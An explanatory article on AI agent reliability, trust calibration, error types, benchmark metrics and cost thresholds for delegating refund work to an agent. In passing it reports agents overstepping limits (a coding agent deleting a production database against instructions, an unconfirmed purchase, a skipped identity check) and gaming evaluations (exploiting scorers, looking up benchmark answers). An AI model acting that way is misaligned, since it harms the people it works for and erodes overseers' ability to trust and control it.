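# Error types, reliability thresholds and trust in autonomous AI agents

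## Delegation, trust and the kinds of error an agent can make

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal and carries out the steps towards it itself, such as looking things up, running other programs, changing records and sending messages. Delegating to an agent means giving it a task and letting it act, with a person checking all, some or none of the work. Pilots and factory operators have delegated to automatic controllers for decades, and psychologists have studied for almost as long when those operators trusted their machines and whether they were right to. Language-model agents raise the same questions over a much wider and messier range of tasks, including how good an agent has to be and how much a person who sees it make a mistake, perhaps a very silly one, should conclude about the rest of its work.

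### Advice and action

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish interactive assistants, which produce advice or content but leave the decision to the user, from tool-using agents, which plan a series of actions and change something in the digital or physical world. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, focus on whether someone sees the output before it takes effect. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before accepting it, and Rabanser and colleagues credit that check with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are still far from dependable. Nobody checks an unattended customer-service bot's output in this way. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

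Replit's coding agent deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. Reading the log afterwards does not undo either action. Air Canada's chatbot is harder to classify, because whether a system advises or acts depends partly on whose decision is being considered. The chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The customer received advice and chose to follow it, but nobody at the airline checked the answer before he saw it, so the airline had in effect delegated the job of stating its own policy.

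An online shop might let an agent handle refund requests. The agent finds the order, checks it against the returns policy, and then issues the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff. It must confirm the customer's identity before opening the account, never disclose another customer's details, and send any refund above $500 to a supervisor. Rabanser and colleagues use an airline agent with very similar rules for several of their illustrations. The shop can run the agent in draft mode, where a clerk reviews each decision before it takes effect, or in live mode, where refunds go out immediately and staff later check a sample, or only the complaints. It can also run small refunds live and large ones in draft. The agent makes the same mistakes in both modes, but in live mode they take effect before anyone can object.

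### Trust and reliance

Trust is the manager's opinion of the agent, and it can differ from reliance, which is whether she switches the agent to live mode.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people at work in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Delegation involves both this attitude and this willingness, so trust here means a person's belief that an agent will do the task well, together with a willingness to bear the risk that it will not. Reliance is the act of handing the agent the task or accepting its work.

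Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a manager with a Christmas backlog and two clerks off sick may start using a refund agent she doesn't trust at all, and an observer who saw only that she had turned it on would misjudge her attitude.

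Delegation also depends on the stakes. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person acts only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The manager can therefore let the agent pay out $20 on its own but not $400, without changing their opinion of it. Trust is also different from being able to predict someone. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everybody can predict his reaction, so nobody brings him bad news.

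Experimenters therefore do well to measure both trust and reliance. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked people to classify images, first alone and then with mock AI advice. They measured trust with a seven-point self-report and reliance through behavior, such as how often people followed advice that contradicted their decision in the first session. Participants saw every recommendation and made the final choice themselves, so applying the results to unattended delegation requires some care.

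### When trust fits the agent

Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability on the task in question. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the corresponding behaviours misuse, or over-reliance, and disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Much of the later research adopted their terms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

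Parasuraman and Riley trace a good deal of disuse to false alarms. If the condition an alarm should detect is rare, most alarms will be false even when the system is fairly accurate, and designers often forget this when they set its sensitivity. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who still work with it. If the shop goes live and leaves one clerk to skim two thousand decisions a week, the clerk will probably approve bad ones, and it seems a bit unfair to call that the clerk's over-reliance.

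A single overall level of trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust reflects differences in what the automation can do, and "specificity" for whether trust applies to particular functions and times. The manager's trust has poor resolution if it hardly changes when the agent goes from 80% correct to 99% correct. It has good specificity if she trusts the agent with lost parcels but not with part-used gift cards, and trusts it less in the week after the returns policy changes.

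Peters and Scharlau describe over-reliance as relying on incorrect advice and under-reliance as not relying on correct advice. These definitions work in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answer to every item. They fit delegation less well, because the manager is settling thousands of cases at once and cannot know in advance which will go wrong. If the agent is right 99.5% of the time and its errors cost little, delegating to it is a sound policy even though a few refunds will be paid by mistake, and it would be odd to call her over-reliant each time one turns up. It makes more sense to judge the policy, given what she could have known. Researchers do not always say whether they are judging individual decisions or the policy behind them. According to a review that Peters and Scharlau cite, 75% of articles on appropriate trust in AI never defined the term.

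### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues name three qualities of the other party that trust should rest on: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the skills that make someone effective in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the truster thinks the other party wishes them well, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. These qualities can vary separately, as in their example of a would-be mentor. A brilliant and honest manager with no attachment to a junior colleague may use the junior's confessed mistakes for the company's benefit, while a kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works can damage the junior's career by accident.

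The scheme may not carry over to software. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties that seem to act with volition, and it is strange to estimate a refund agent's goodwill towards the shop. Lee and See avoid this problem by adapting the three terms to automation. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and has done. Integrity becomes process, meaning whether it works in a way that suits the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. For the refund agent, performance is its record of correct payments, and process is whether it consults the current policy or guesses from the tone of the email. Purpose could matter a lot to a customer. If the vendor tuned the agent to keep payouts low, the customer has reason to distrust it however well it reads invoices.

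Pan and colleagues caution that an agent is neither a moral subject nor a control that anyone can hold accountable. They recommend that its owner specify its work as carefully as a junior operator's and restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted service account, with permission checks that the agent cannot waive. By that standard, the $500 limit should be built into the payment system as well as written in the agent's instructions.

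Ability is the part of the model that matters most for what people conclude from errors, because Mayer and colleagues tie it to a domain. Someone with great technical skill may have earned trust on analytic work and still be the wrong person to ring an important customer. Their model implies that judgements of ability may not generalise across dissimilar tasks. They put this forward as a theoretical proposition for others to test, and it doesn't specify how dissimilar two tasks have to be. It therefore doesn't settle whether refunds for damaged goods and refunds for late delivery are one domain or two.

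### Capability, reliability and competence

Some of the confusion about what agents are good for comes from using one word for both capability and reliability. Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how dependably it does those things. A reliable agent performs consistently when a task is repeated and when the request or surroundings change slightly, and its failures are predictable and do limited harm. Competence is capability and reliability together, judged for a stated task domain, which is the range of tasks and conditions in which the agent is meant to work.

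Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. The agent is capable of handling the request but unreliable, and treating customers in the same position differently could expose the company to legal trouble and bad feeling. Repeatability alone does not make an agent competent, since an agent that refuses every request is perfectly repeatable but useless. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which researchers can measure by running the same tasks many times and varying the conditions. They concede that a flawless agent would trivially be reliable, but argue that current agents are too far from flawless for this to matter much.

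Engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability, which is the chance that a system will do its job for a set length of time, under stated conditions, without failing. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that it transfers directly to agents. It needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed conditions, and an agent on the open web has none of these. Pan and colleagues are more hopeful about the engineering tradition, but they require much the same things before anyone makes a reliability claim: a definition of failure, a stated range of conditions, and documented evidence that is no longer valid once the system changes. The shop is in a better position than most because it knows roughly what its customers ask for and can write down what counts as a wrong refund. But if the vendor replaces the underlying model, the shop's earlier records describe a somewhat different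 agent.

### Sorting errors

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say, roughly, that accuracy is about how often an agent fails and reliability is about what the failures are like. Any one failure raises at least six questions, and answering one rarely answers the others.

An easy-task error is a failure on a task that most people would find easy. An unreasonable error is a wrong result of a kind that no sensible person would produce, however hard the task. If the refund agent reads an order date of 03/04 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April, and refuses the refund as too late, it has made an easy-task error, but a reasonable one, because a tired clerk might well do the same. If a customer returns part of an order that she paid for with a gift card, a discount code and a foreign credit card, most people would struggle to work out what she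 is owed, but no sensible person would send her more than she paid for the whole order. An agent that does so has made an unreasonable error on a hard task. The distinction matters because easy-task errors can lower trust, and people may be reacting to the ease of the task or to the absurdity of the answer.

How foolish an error looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. An email that opens "Dear Toaster" is absurd, but it does the shop no harm beyond some embarrassment. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents with the same 80% accuracy, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents. The size of an error also doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. Underpaying a customer by $300 is a large error that a second payment fixes, whereas sending her home address to a stranger can't be undone, even though no money is involved.

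Errors also differ in how they are spread across cases. An agent might wrongly refuse one request in twenty at random, or it might have the same error rate because it wrongly refuses every order with two delivery addresses. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the fixed pattern, since the owner can find it, repair it or route those orders to a clerk. That seems right provided somebody does find it, but until then the agent refuses the same customers every time.

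Errors differ in how easily a checker would notice them. A $4,000 refund on a $40 kettle is obvious. A $450 refund to the wrong one of two customers called J. Martin looks like any other line in the log, although it does far more damage than a greeting that reads "Dear Toaster", which anyone would spot. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current and the technician accepts it, yet no single component appears to fail. Adding a second agent as the checker may help less than one would hope, because agents built on the same model tended to fail together in experiments that Pan and colleagues cite.

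Finally, whether the agent broke an instruction is separate from whether its result was correct. Pan and colleagues count policy violations and unauthorized actions as failures in themselves, and they count it as a success when a system recognises that it has too little basis for a decision and hands the case to a person. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no harm followed, and a company that scored only outcomes would have counted the call as a success, even though the next caller to quote a reference might have guessed it.

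## Measuring how well an agent does a delegated task

Evaluators usually summarize an agent's performance with one number, its mean success rate, which is the share of test tasks it completes. Rabanser and colleagues object that this number hides how the failures are spread over tasks and how much harm they do. The mean is enough for a manager who only wants to budget for mistakes that all cost roughly the same. If the online shop gets a thousand different refund requests a day, an agent with 90% mean success will get about a hundred wrong, however the failures are spread. The manager needs other measures to decide which refunds to keep for the clerks, to predict whether a case that went well in testing will go well again, and to estimate how bad the hundred mistakes are likely to be.

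### Repeated attempts

Two of those measures come from running each task several times. pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trace pass@k to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on language models that write code, and pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, a customer-service test. pass@k suits code because a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep the one that works. It suits an unattended refund agent much less, because the customer gets the first refund the agent issues.

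If the agent succeeds on a given task with probability p, and attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k. Averaging over tasks gives pass@k and pass^k. Three invented agents with the same mean come out very differently:

| Agent | Chance of success on each task | Mean | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.9 on every task | 0.90 | above 0.99 | 0.43 |
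| Mixed | 1.0 on half the tasks, 0.8 on the other half | 0.90 | above 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Fixed | 1.0 on nine tasks in ten, 0 on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The fixed agent has the lowest pass@8 and the highest pass^8. A manager can give a clerk the requests that the fixed agent fails on, whereas the even agent might fail on any request.

pass^k only covers repeated attempts at the same task, so it measures whether success on a tested case will last. pass^8 is therefore not the chance of completing eight different tasks in a row, which is 0.9^8, or 0.43, for all three agents if the tasks are drawn at random.

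Real agents lie somewhere between the even and the fixed pattern. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models three attempts at each of a range of office-style tasks with simulated services. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 80.8% of the 161 general workflow tasks at least once (pass@3), but Opus solved 70.8% all three times (pass^3) and Gemini 55.9%. Of the 130 tasks that each model solved at least once, Opus failed at least one attempt on 16 and Gemini on 40. Gemini's results were still far from the even pattern. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task and solved 80.8% at least once, it would solve about 8% all three times.

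Peng and colleagues ran 13 newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 industrial data-analysis tasks. Depending on the agent, pass@3 was between 23% and 37% and pass^3 between 10% and 29%. These results can't be compared with those in Claw-Eval, because the tasks and the rules for passing differ. In Claw-Eval, Ye and colleagues pass any attempt that scores above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attempt can pass with part of the job undone, although a forbidden action brings the score to zero. Three attempts are also few, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will succeed three times in a row about half the time.

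### Task length

Another measure of competence is the length of task an agent can manage. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people take to complete each test task, then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that length. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. These lengths are based on human working time, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in ten minutes.

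The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that links the 50% and 80% horizons. It assumes that a long task is a chain of steps, that a mistake at any step ruins the whole task, and that the chance of a mistake is constant for each minute the task would take a human. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Setting this probability to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h.

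An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of 97 minutes, a 90% horizon of 46 minutes and a 99% horizon of a little over four minutes. Someone who wants to leave the agent unattended probably cares more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

Anyone with both horizons for one agent can check the model by dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon, which should give about 0.32. Suppose evaluators measured a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, a ratio of 0.1. The agent would be failing short tasks more often than a constant failure rate allows, given how well it handles long ones. One explanation would be that some tasks defeat the agent even when they are short, while it can work on others for hours. In that case, the owner would do better to find the tasks that defeat the agent than to limit it to short ones. A ratio well above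 0.32 would suggest that the agent handles short tasks well but loses track of what it is doing as tasks get longer.

A time horizon also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. Agents sometimes reach the required result by exploiting the program that scores them. An evaluator can count such runs as successes, count them as failures or leave them out, and each choice may give a quite different horizon for the same agent.

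### Tests on τ-bench and GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of the four parts of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety), using two existing sets of tasks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent provides customer service to a simulated customer, looking up and changing records under a written policy. It succeeds only if the database ends in the expected state. Other researchers had found faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. GAIA consists of questions that people typically answer correctly over 90% of the time, but that require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of these questions, in three levels of difficulty, and the agent's answer had to match the expected one apart from formatting.

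They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Any remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't have this setting and ran on their defaults.

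The researchers then had another model reword each request five times in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. They also made some tool calls fail and altered the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the logs for broken rules.

Some figures below come from the Princeton University research group's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's results over the two benchmarks. τ-bench accuracy is based on only 26 airline tasks, so each task is worth nearly four percentage points and small gaps between agents mean little.

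### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by taking the share of successful runs on a task, p̂, and computing (2p̂ − 1)². A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's score is the average over tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would still average 0.2, because its results would sometimes agree by chance.

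An earlier version of the formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so older published scores are too low. Princeton University corrected the formula after four readers independently pointed out the error.

On the corrected measure, the agents score between 0.55 and 0.87. The agent with the highest overall reliability scores 0.83, which means its runs disagreed on roughly 18 to 27% of tasks, depending on how uneven the splits were, and that is a lot for a refund desk.

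Rabanser and colleagues want outcome consistency to be independent of accuracy, but it isn't quite. An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs can't average below 0.36, whereas one that succeeds on half of them can fall almost to zero. Very high or very low accuracy therefore keeps the score up. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, at 16.7%, fails so consistently that it scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen.

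They also measure whether the agent reaches its result the same way each time. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions. On the dashboard, the frequency scores run from 0.77 to 0.90 and the order scores from 0.58 to 0.78, so agents tend to choose similar actions but perform them in a different order. This would matter more to an auditor reconstructing why a refund was issued than to the customer. The researchers accept that variety can be useful in open-ended work and suggest omitting these scores when evaluating it.

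Resource consistency measures how similar repeated runs of the same task are in the time, money and computation they use. It equals e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of each resource divided by its mean, averaged over the resources. Scores between 0.68 and 0.81 correspond to an average standard deviation of about 20 to 40% of the mean.

Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

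### Robustness

Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. Like the mean success rate, it can hide changes in individual results. If customers reword their requests and the agent fails ten tasks it had completed but completes ten it had failed, it still scores 1.00, even though the outcome changed for twenty customers.

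Rewording a task still noticeably lowers agents' performance. The dashboard scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96, and Rabanser and colleagues find larger losses on GAIA than on τ-bench. Their explanation is that an agent that slightly misreads an airline customer's request in τ-bench still ends up taking one of a few permitted actions, while misreading a GAIA research question can start it on an entirely different search.

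Scores for handling failed tool calls are much better, at 0.81 to 1.00, with most agents close to the top. The researchers find it odd that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with a customer's phrasing. Part of the explanation may be that their test of technical failures was mild. It started a fault in one in five tool calls, but in the published code, the test program itself then tried to recover up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three attempts fail only about a tenth of the time, so the agent would have met a fault in roughly 2% of its calls.

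Ye and colleagues used a harsher test, in which each call to a simulated service had a fault with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Seven in ten faults were error messages, such as a refusal because of too many requests, and the rest were delays of a few seconds. They ran three models on the general tasks at each rate. As faults became more frequent, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best. At the highest rate it solved 56.5% of tasks three times out of three, down from about 71%, and the gap between its pass@3 and its pass^3 grew from 9.9 points to 20.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 fell nearly twice as much as GLM-5-Turbo's, although their scores without faults were within about a point of each other.

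The two experiments are compatible. Agents can usually get around a fault on at least one attempt, and a few faults barely affect their average, but frequent faults make success on any particular attempt much less dependable. The fault scores of Rabanser and colleagues are reassuring if the shop's payment system fails once a month, but those of Ye and colleagues are a better guide if it returns errors all afternoon every Saturday.

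### Predictability

Predictability measures whether an agent's stated confidence helps people decide which of its work to check. A well-calibrated agent is right on about 80% of the tasks where it says it is 80% confident. To score calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, average the gaps weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1.

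An agent can be well calibrated and still not help anyone find its errors. If the refund agent is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every decision, it is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't tell which 10% of its decisions are wrong. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination. They pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5.

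Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, and dashboard scores now range from 0.36 to 0.93. Discrimination scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75. Discrimination has stagnated or worsened on GAIA and has generally improved on τ-bench, but from a low base. Most models' accuracy on τ-bench hardly rises if the owner keeps only their most confident answers, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gain even modestly. Every model is also severely overconfident on τ-bench, though the newer Claude models are modestly less so. Since τ-bench is the benchmark closest to a refund desk, the general improvement in calibration is not a good reason for the shop's manager to let the agent decide which cases a clerk sees.

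For the overall predictability score, the researchers subtract the Brier score from 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (0 or 1) across tasks. The predictability score rewards both calibration and discrimination, but it also rises with accuracy once accuracy is above 50%. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and scores 0.81. The next two, at about 79%, score 0.80 each. All three would have scored higher if they had reported their own average success rate as their confidence on every task.

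These results show only that agents don't predict their failures well when asked afterwards. The failures may still be predictable in other ways. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because ordinary customers can't see a model's internal workings, and they mention alternatives such as having a second model read the log. The shop could also use its own records, since a history of wrong refunds on gift cards may be a better warning than the agent's confidence.

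### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" only for harm an agent does while attempting a legitimate task. On τ-bench, they check whether the agent verified the customer's identity, charged and refunded the right amounts, avoided unauthorised changes, and resisted pressure to make exceptions to the policy. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Severity is the weight of the worst violation in each task that has one, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity.

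Compliance on the dashboard ranges from 0.67 to 0.99, and recent models violate the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but ten of the fifteen agents on the dashboard have a harm score of 0.50 or less, which means that the tasks in which they broke rules average at least medium severity. The severity boundaries are also lenient. The instructions to GPT-4o describe exposure of personal data as a high-severity error worth 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the formula counts everything from 5.5 to 8 as medium.

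They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that does serious harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99. With two thousand decisions a week, the shop would have twenty serious incidents a week. The manager would learn more from how many high-severity violations there were, and what they were, than from the score.

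The number of violations found also depends on the method used to detect them. Ye and colleagues compared a language-model judge with a system that adds fixed rules, such as an automatic check for a forbidden action in the record of tool calls. The judge had the full transcript and the grading program's code, but it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined system found, or 44%. When given access to the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Twenty-seven is a small number, and the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, so the percentage may not apply to GPT-4o. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that the compliance scores of Rabanser and colleagues are somewhat too high. They acknowledge that using a language model as judge raises its own reliability concerns, and they want people to validate the results.

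### Reliability and accuracy over time

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They found that over 24 months of new models, this score improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the fifteen agents on the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

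Some of that contrast comes from the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and every agent already scores at least 0.84 on it, so that third had little room to rise. Outcome consistency is also less flat than the headline result suggests, since the four most accurate agents have the four highest consistency scores. The finding of weak discrimination is more convincing, because the agents had plenty of room to improve on that scale and haven't done so.

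These results cover two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and feeds it the results, and it can greatly affect the model's score. *HAL*, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with the HAL team's own, especially after the team corrected some grading errors. The team then declared the benchmark solved. The shop is buying a model and a scaffold together, so a score for the same model in a different scaffold is only a rough guide. Scores can also depend on the model's settings. When Ye and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning level from low to high, its pass^3 on general tasks rose by 23.6 points, whereas GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7.

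### What counts as success

All of these measures depend on marks of success or failure, which can be wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, accuracy rose for every agent and calibration improved greatly. Some agents had looked overconfident because a bad answer key marked their confident, correct answers as wrong.

Errors in a test's set-up can also inflate an agent's score. While auditing their GAIA set-up, the team at Princeton University found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file and on public websites. In many cases, an agent had looked up the answer on one of those sites. The team blocked access to these sources before producing the current scores. They also added missing software, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Those failures would have looked like a very consistent weakness in the agents.

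DMAIC-Bench raises a harder problem because the evaluator must decide whether to judge the agent's actions or its conclusions. Peng and colleagues based the tasks on factory quality control, where one check determines whether the next analysis is valid. For instance, if the measuring gauge accounts for more than 30% of the observed variation, an analysis of what causes the variation is worthless, and the agent should stop or take another route. The benchmark includes matched versions of the tasks that reach the same point with different data, so the agent should continue in one version but not in the other.

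The 13 agents averaged 92% correct decisions when they should have carried on and 19% when they should have stopped or changed course. They often made the wrong decision despite having the evidence they needed. In 174 cases, the agent correctly recorded a failed check, then ran the analysis that the check ruled out.

That scoring is strict, since running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. So Peng and colleagues asked certified quality-control experts to read a sample of the reports. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). On the same sample, the agents were right 17% of the time by the strict scoring and 50% by the experts' judgement. A factory manager who only reads the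 report would care about the 50%. If the agent can also act on its analysis, for example by adjusting a machine, the 17% may be more relevant.

On the 18 tasks that required a change of course, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. The best agent completed 2 of the 18 three times in a row.

Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that a justified stop counted as finishing the job. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should stop or change course, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should carry on. The other twelve agents stayed below 50% on stopping or changing course, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's score didn't change. For GPT-6 Astra, at least, whoever writes the instructions can influence which of the two mistakes it makes more often.

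## How reliable an agent must be before delegating pays

The shop's manager needs a reliability threshold as well as a success rate to decide what to do with her refund agent. The threshold is the success rate above which delegating is better than not delegating. It depends on what errors cost and how easily a clerk can catch them.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the agent handles a case correctly with probability p. Each correct case saves the shop an amount B compared with having a clerk do it, and each uncaught error leaves the shop worse off by L. In live mode, with nobody checking, the agent saves an average of pB − (1 − p)L per case. Delegating beats doing the work by hand when this is above zero, which means

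p > L/(B + L).

If the agent saves $4 of a clerk's time on each correct case, and a wrong decision costs the shop $36 on average in complaint handling and write-offs, the threshold is 36/40, or 0.90. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two amounts, so if an error costs 99 times what a correct case saves, the agent has to be right 99% of the time.

In draft mode, a clerk reviews every decision at a cost of c per case and catches a share d of the errors. The clerk redoes those cases by hand, so the shop saves nothing on them but avoids the loss. The average saving is pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c, and draft mode beats doing everything by hand when

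p > (c + (1 − d)L)/(B + (1 − d)L).

The review prevents an average loss of (1 − p)dL per case. When that falls below c, the review costs more than it saves, so dropping it pays when

p > 1 − c/(dL).

If a review costs $1 and catches 90% of errors, these thresholds are about 0.61 and 0.97. The manager should leave the work to the clerks if the agent's success rate is below 0.61, use draft mode up to 0.97, and go live above that. The average saving per case, compared with doing the work by hand, is:

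| Success rate | Live mode | Draft mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −$12.00 | −$0.04 |
| 0.80 | −$4.00 | $1.48 |
| 0.90 | $0.00 | $2.24 |
| 0.95 | $2.00 | $2.62 |
| 0.99 | $3.60 | $2.92 |

Between 0.90 and 0.97, live mode is better than having no agent but worse than draft mode. A manager who forgets about draft mode might go live at 0.92, and with two thousand decisions a week she would give up about $3,200 a week.

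With these amounts, a $1 review that catches fewer than about 28% of errors isn't worth paying for at any agent success rate. In that case, the manager should keep the clerks on the job until the agent's success rate reaches 0.90, then switch directly to live mode.

The calculation also assumes that clerks make no mistakes. If they get 3% of refunds wrong, at the same cost per mistake, the threshold at which live mode beats manual work falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

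### How visible the errors are

The share of errors that a clerk catches, and the time it takes, depend on what the errors look like. With B and L unchanged, the thresholds are:

| Errors | Cost of review | Share caught | Draft mode pays from | Dropping the review pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring | $0.20 | 99% | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | $1.00 | 90% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Subtle | $1.00 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.94 |

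An agent that is wrong 87% of the time can be worth using if every wrong answer is obvious nonsense, because a clerk can discard those answers in seconds and each good one saves $4. Real clerks would probably lose patience well before that error rate, and the calculation ignores the time customers spend waiting for a useless draft. Still, an agent with glaring errors can be worth more than a much more accurate one with subtle errors. The agent with glaring errors saves $2.93 a case in draft mode when it is 80% correct, while the one with subtle errors saves $2.80 in its best mode even when it is 97% correct.

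Subtle errors also make it worthwhile to drop the review sooner, at 0.94 instead of 0.97, because the clerk catches too few of them to justify spending the dollar, not because the agent is any better.

Visibility helps much less in live mode, where the threshold is 0.90 in all three cases because nobody checks before the money goes out. The exception is an error that the customer reports. Customers will usually write in if they receive $30 too little but mostly won't if they receive $30 too much, so the shop can't rely on them to catch overpayments.

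Even a foolish error can be hard to spot. A refund larger than the whole order may look normal on the screen if the order involved a gift card and two currencies.

### What the model leaves out

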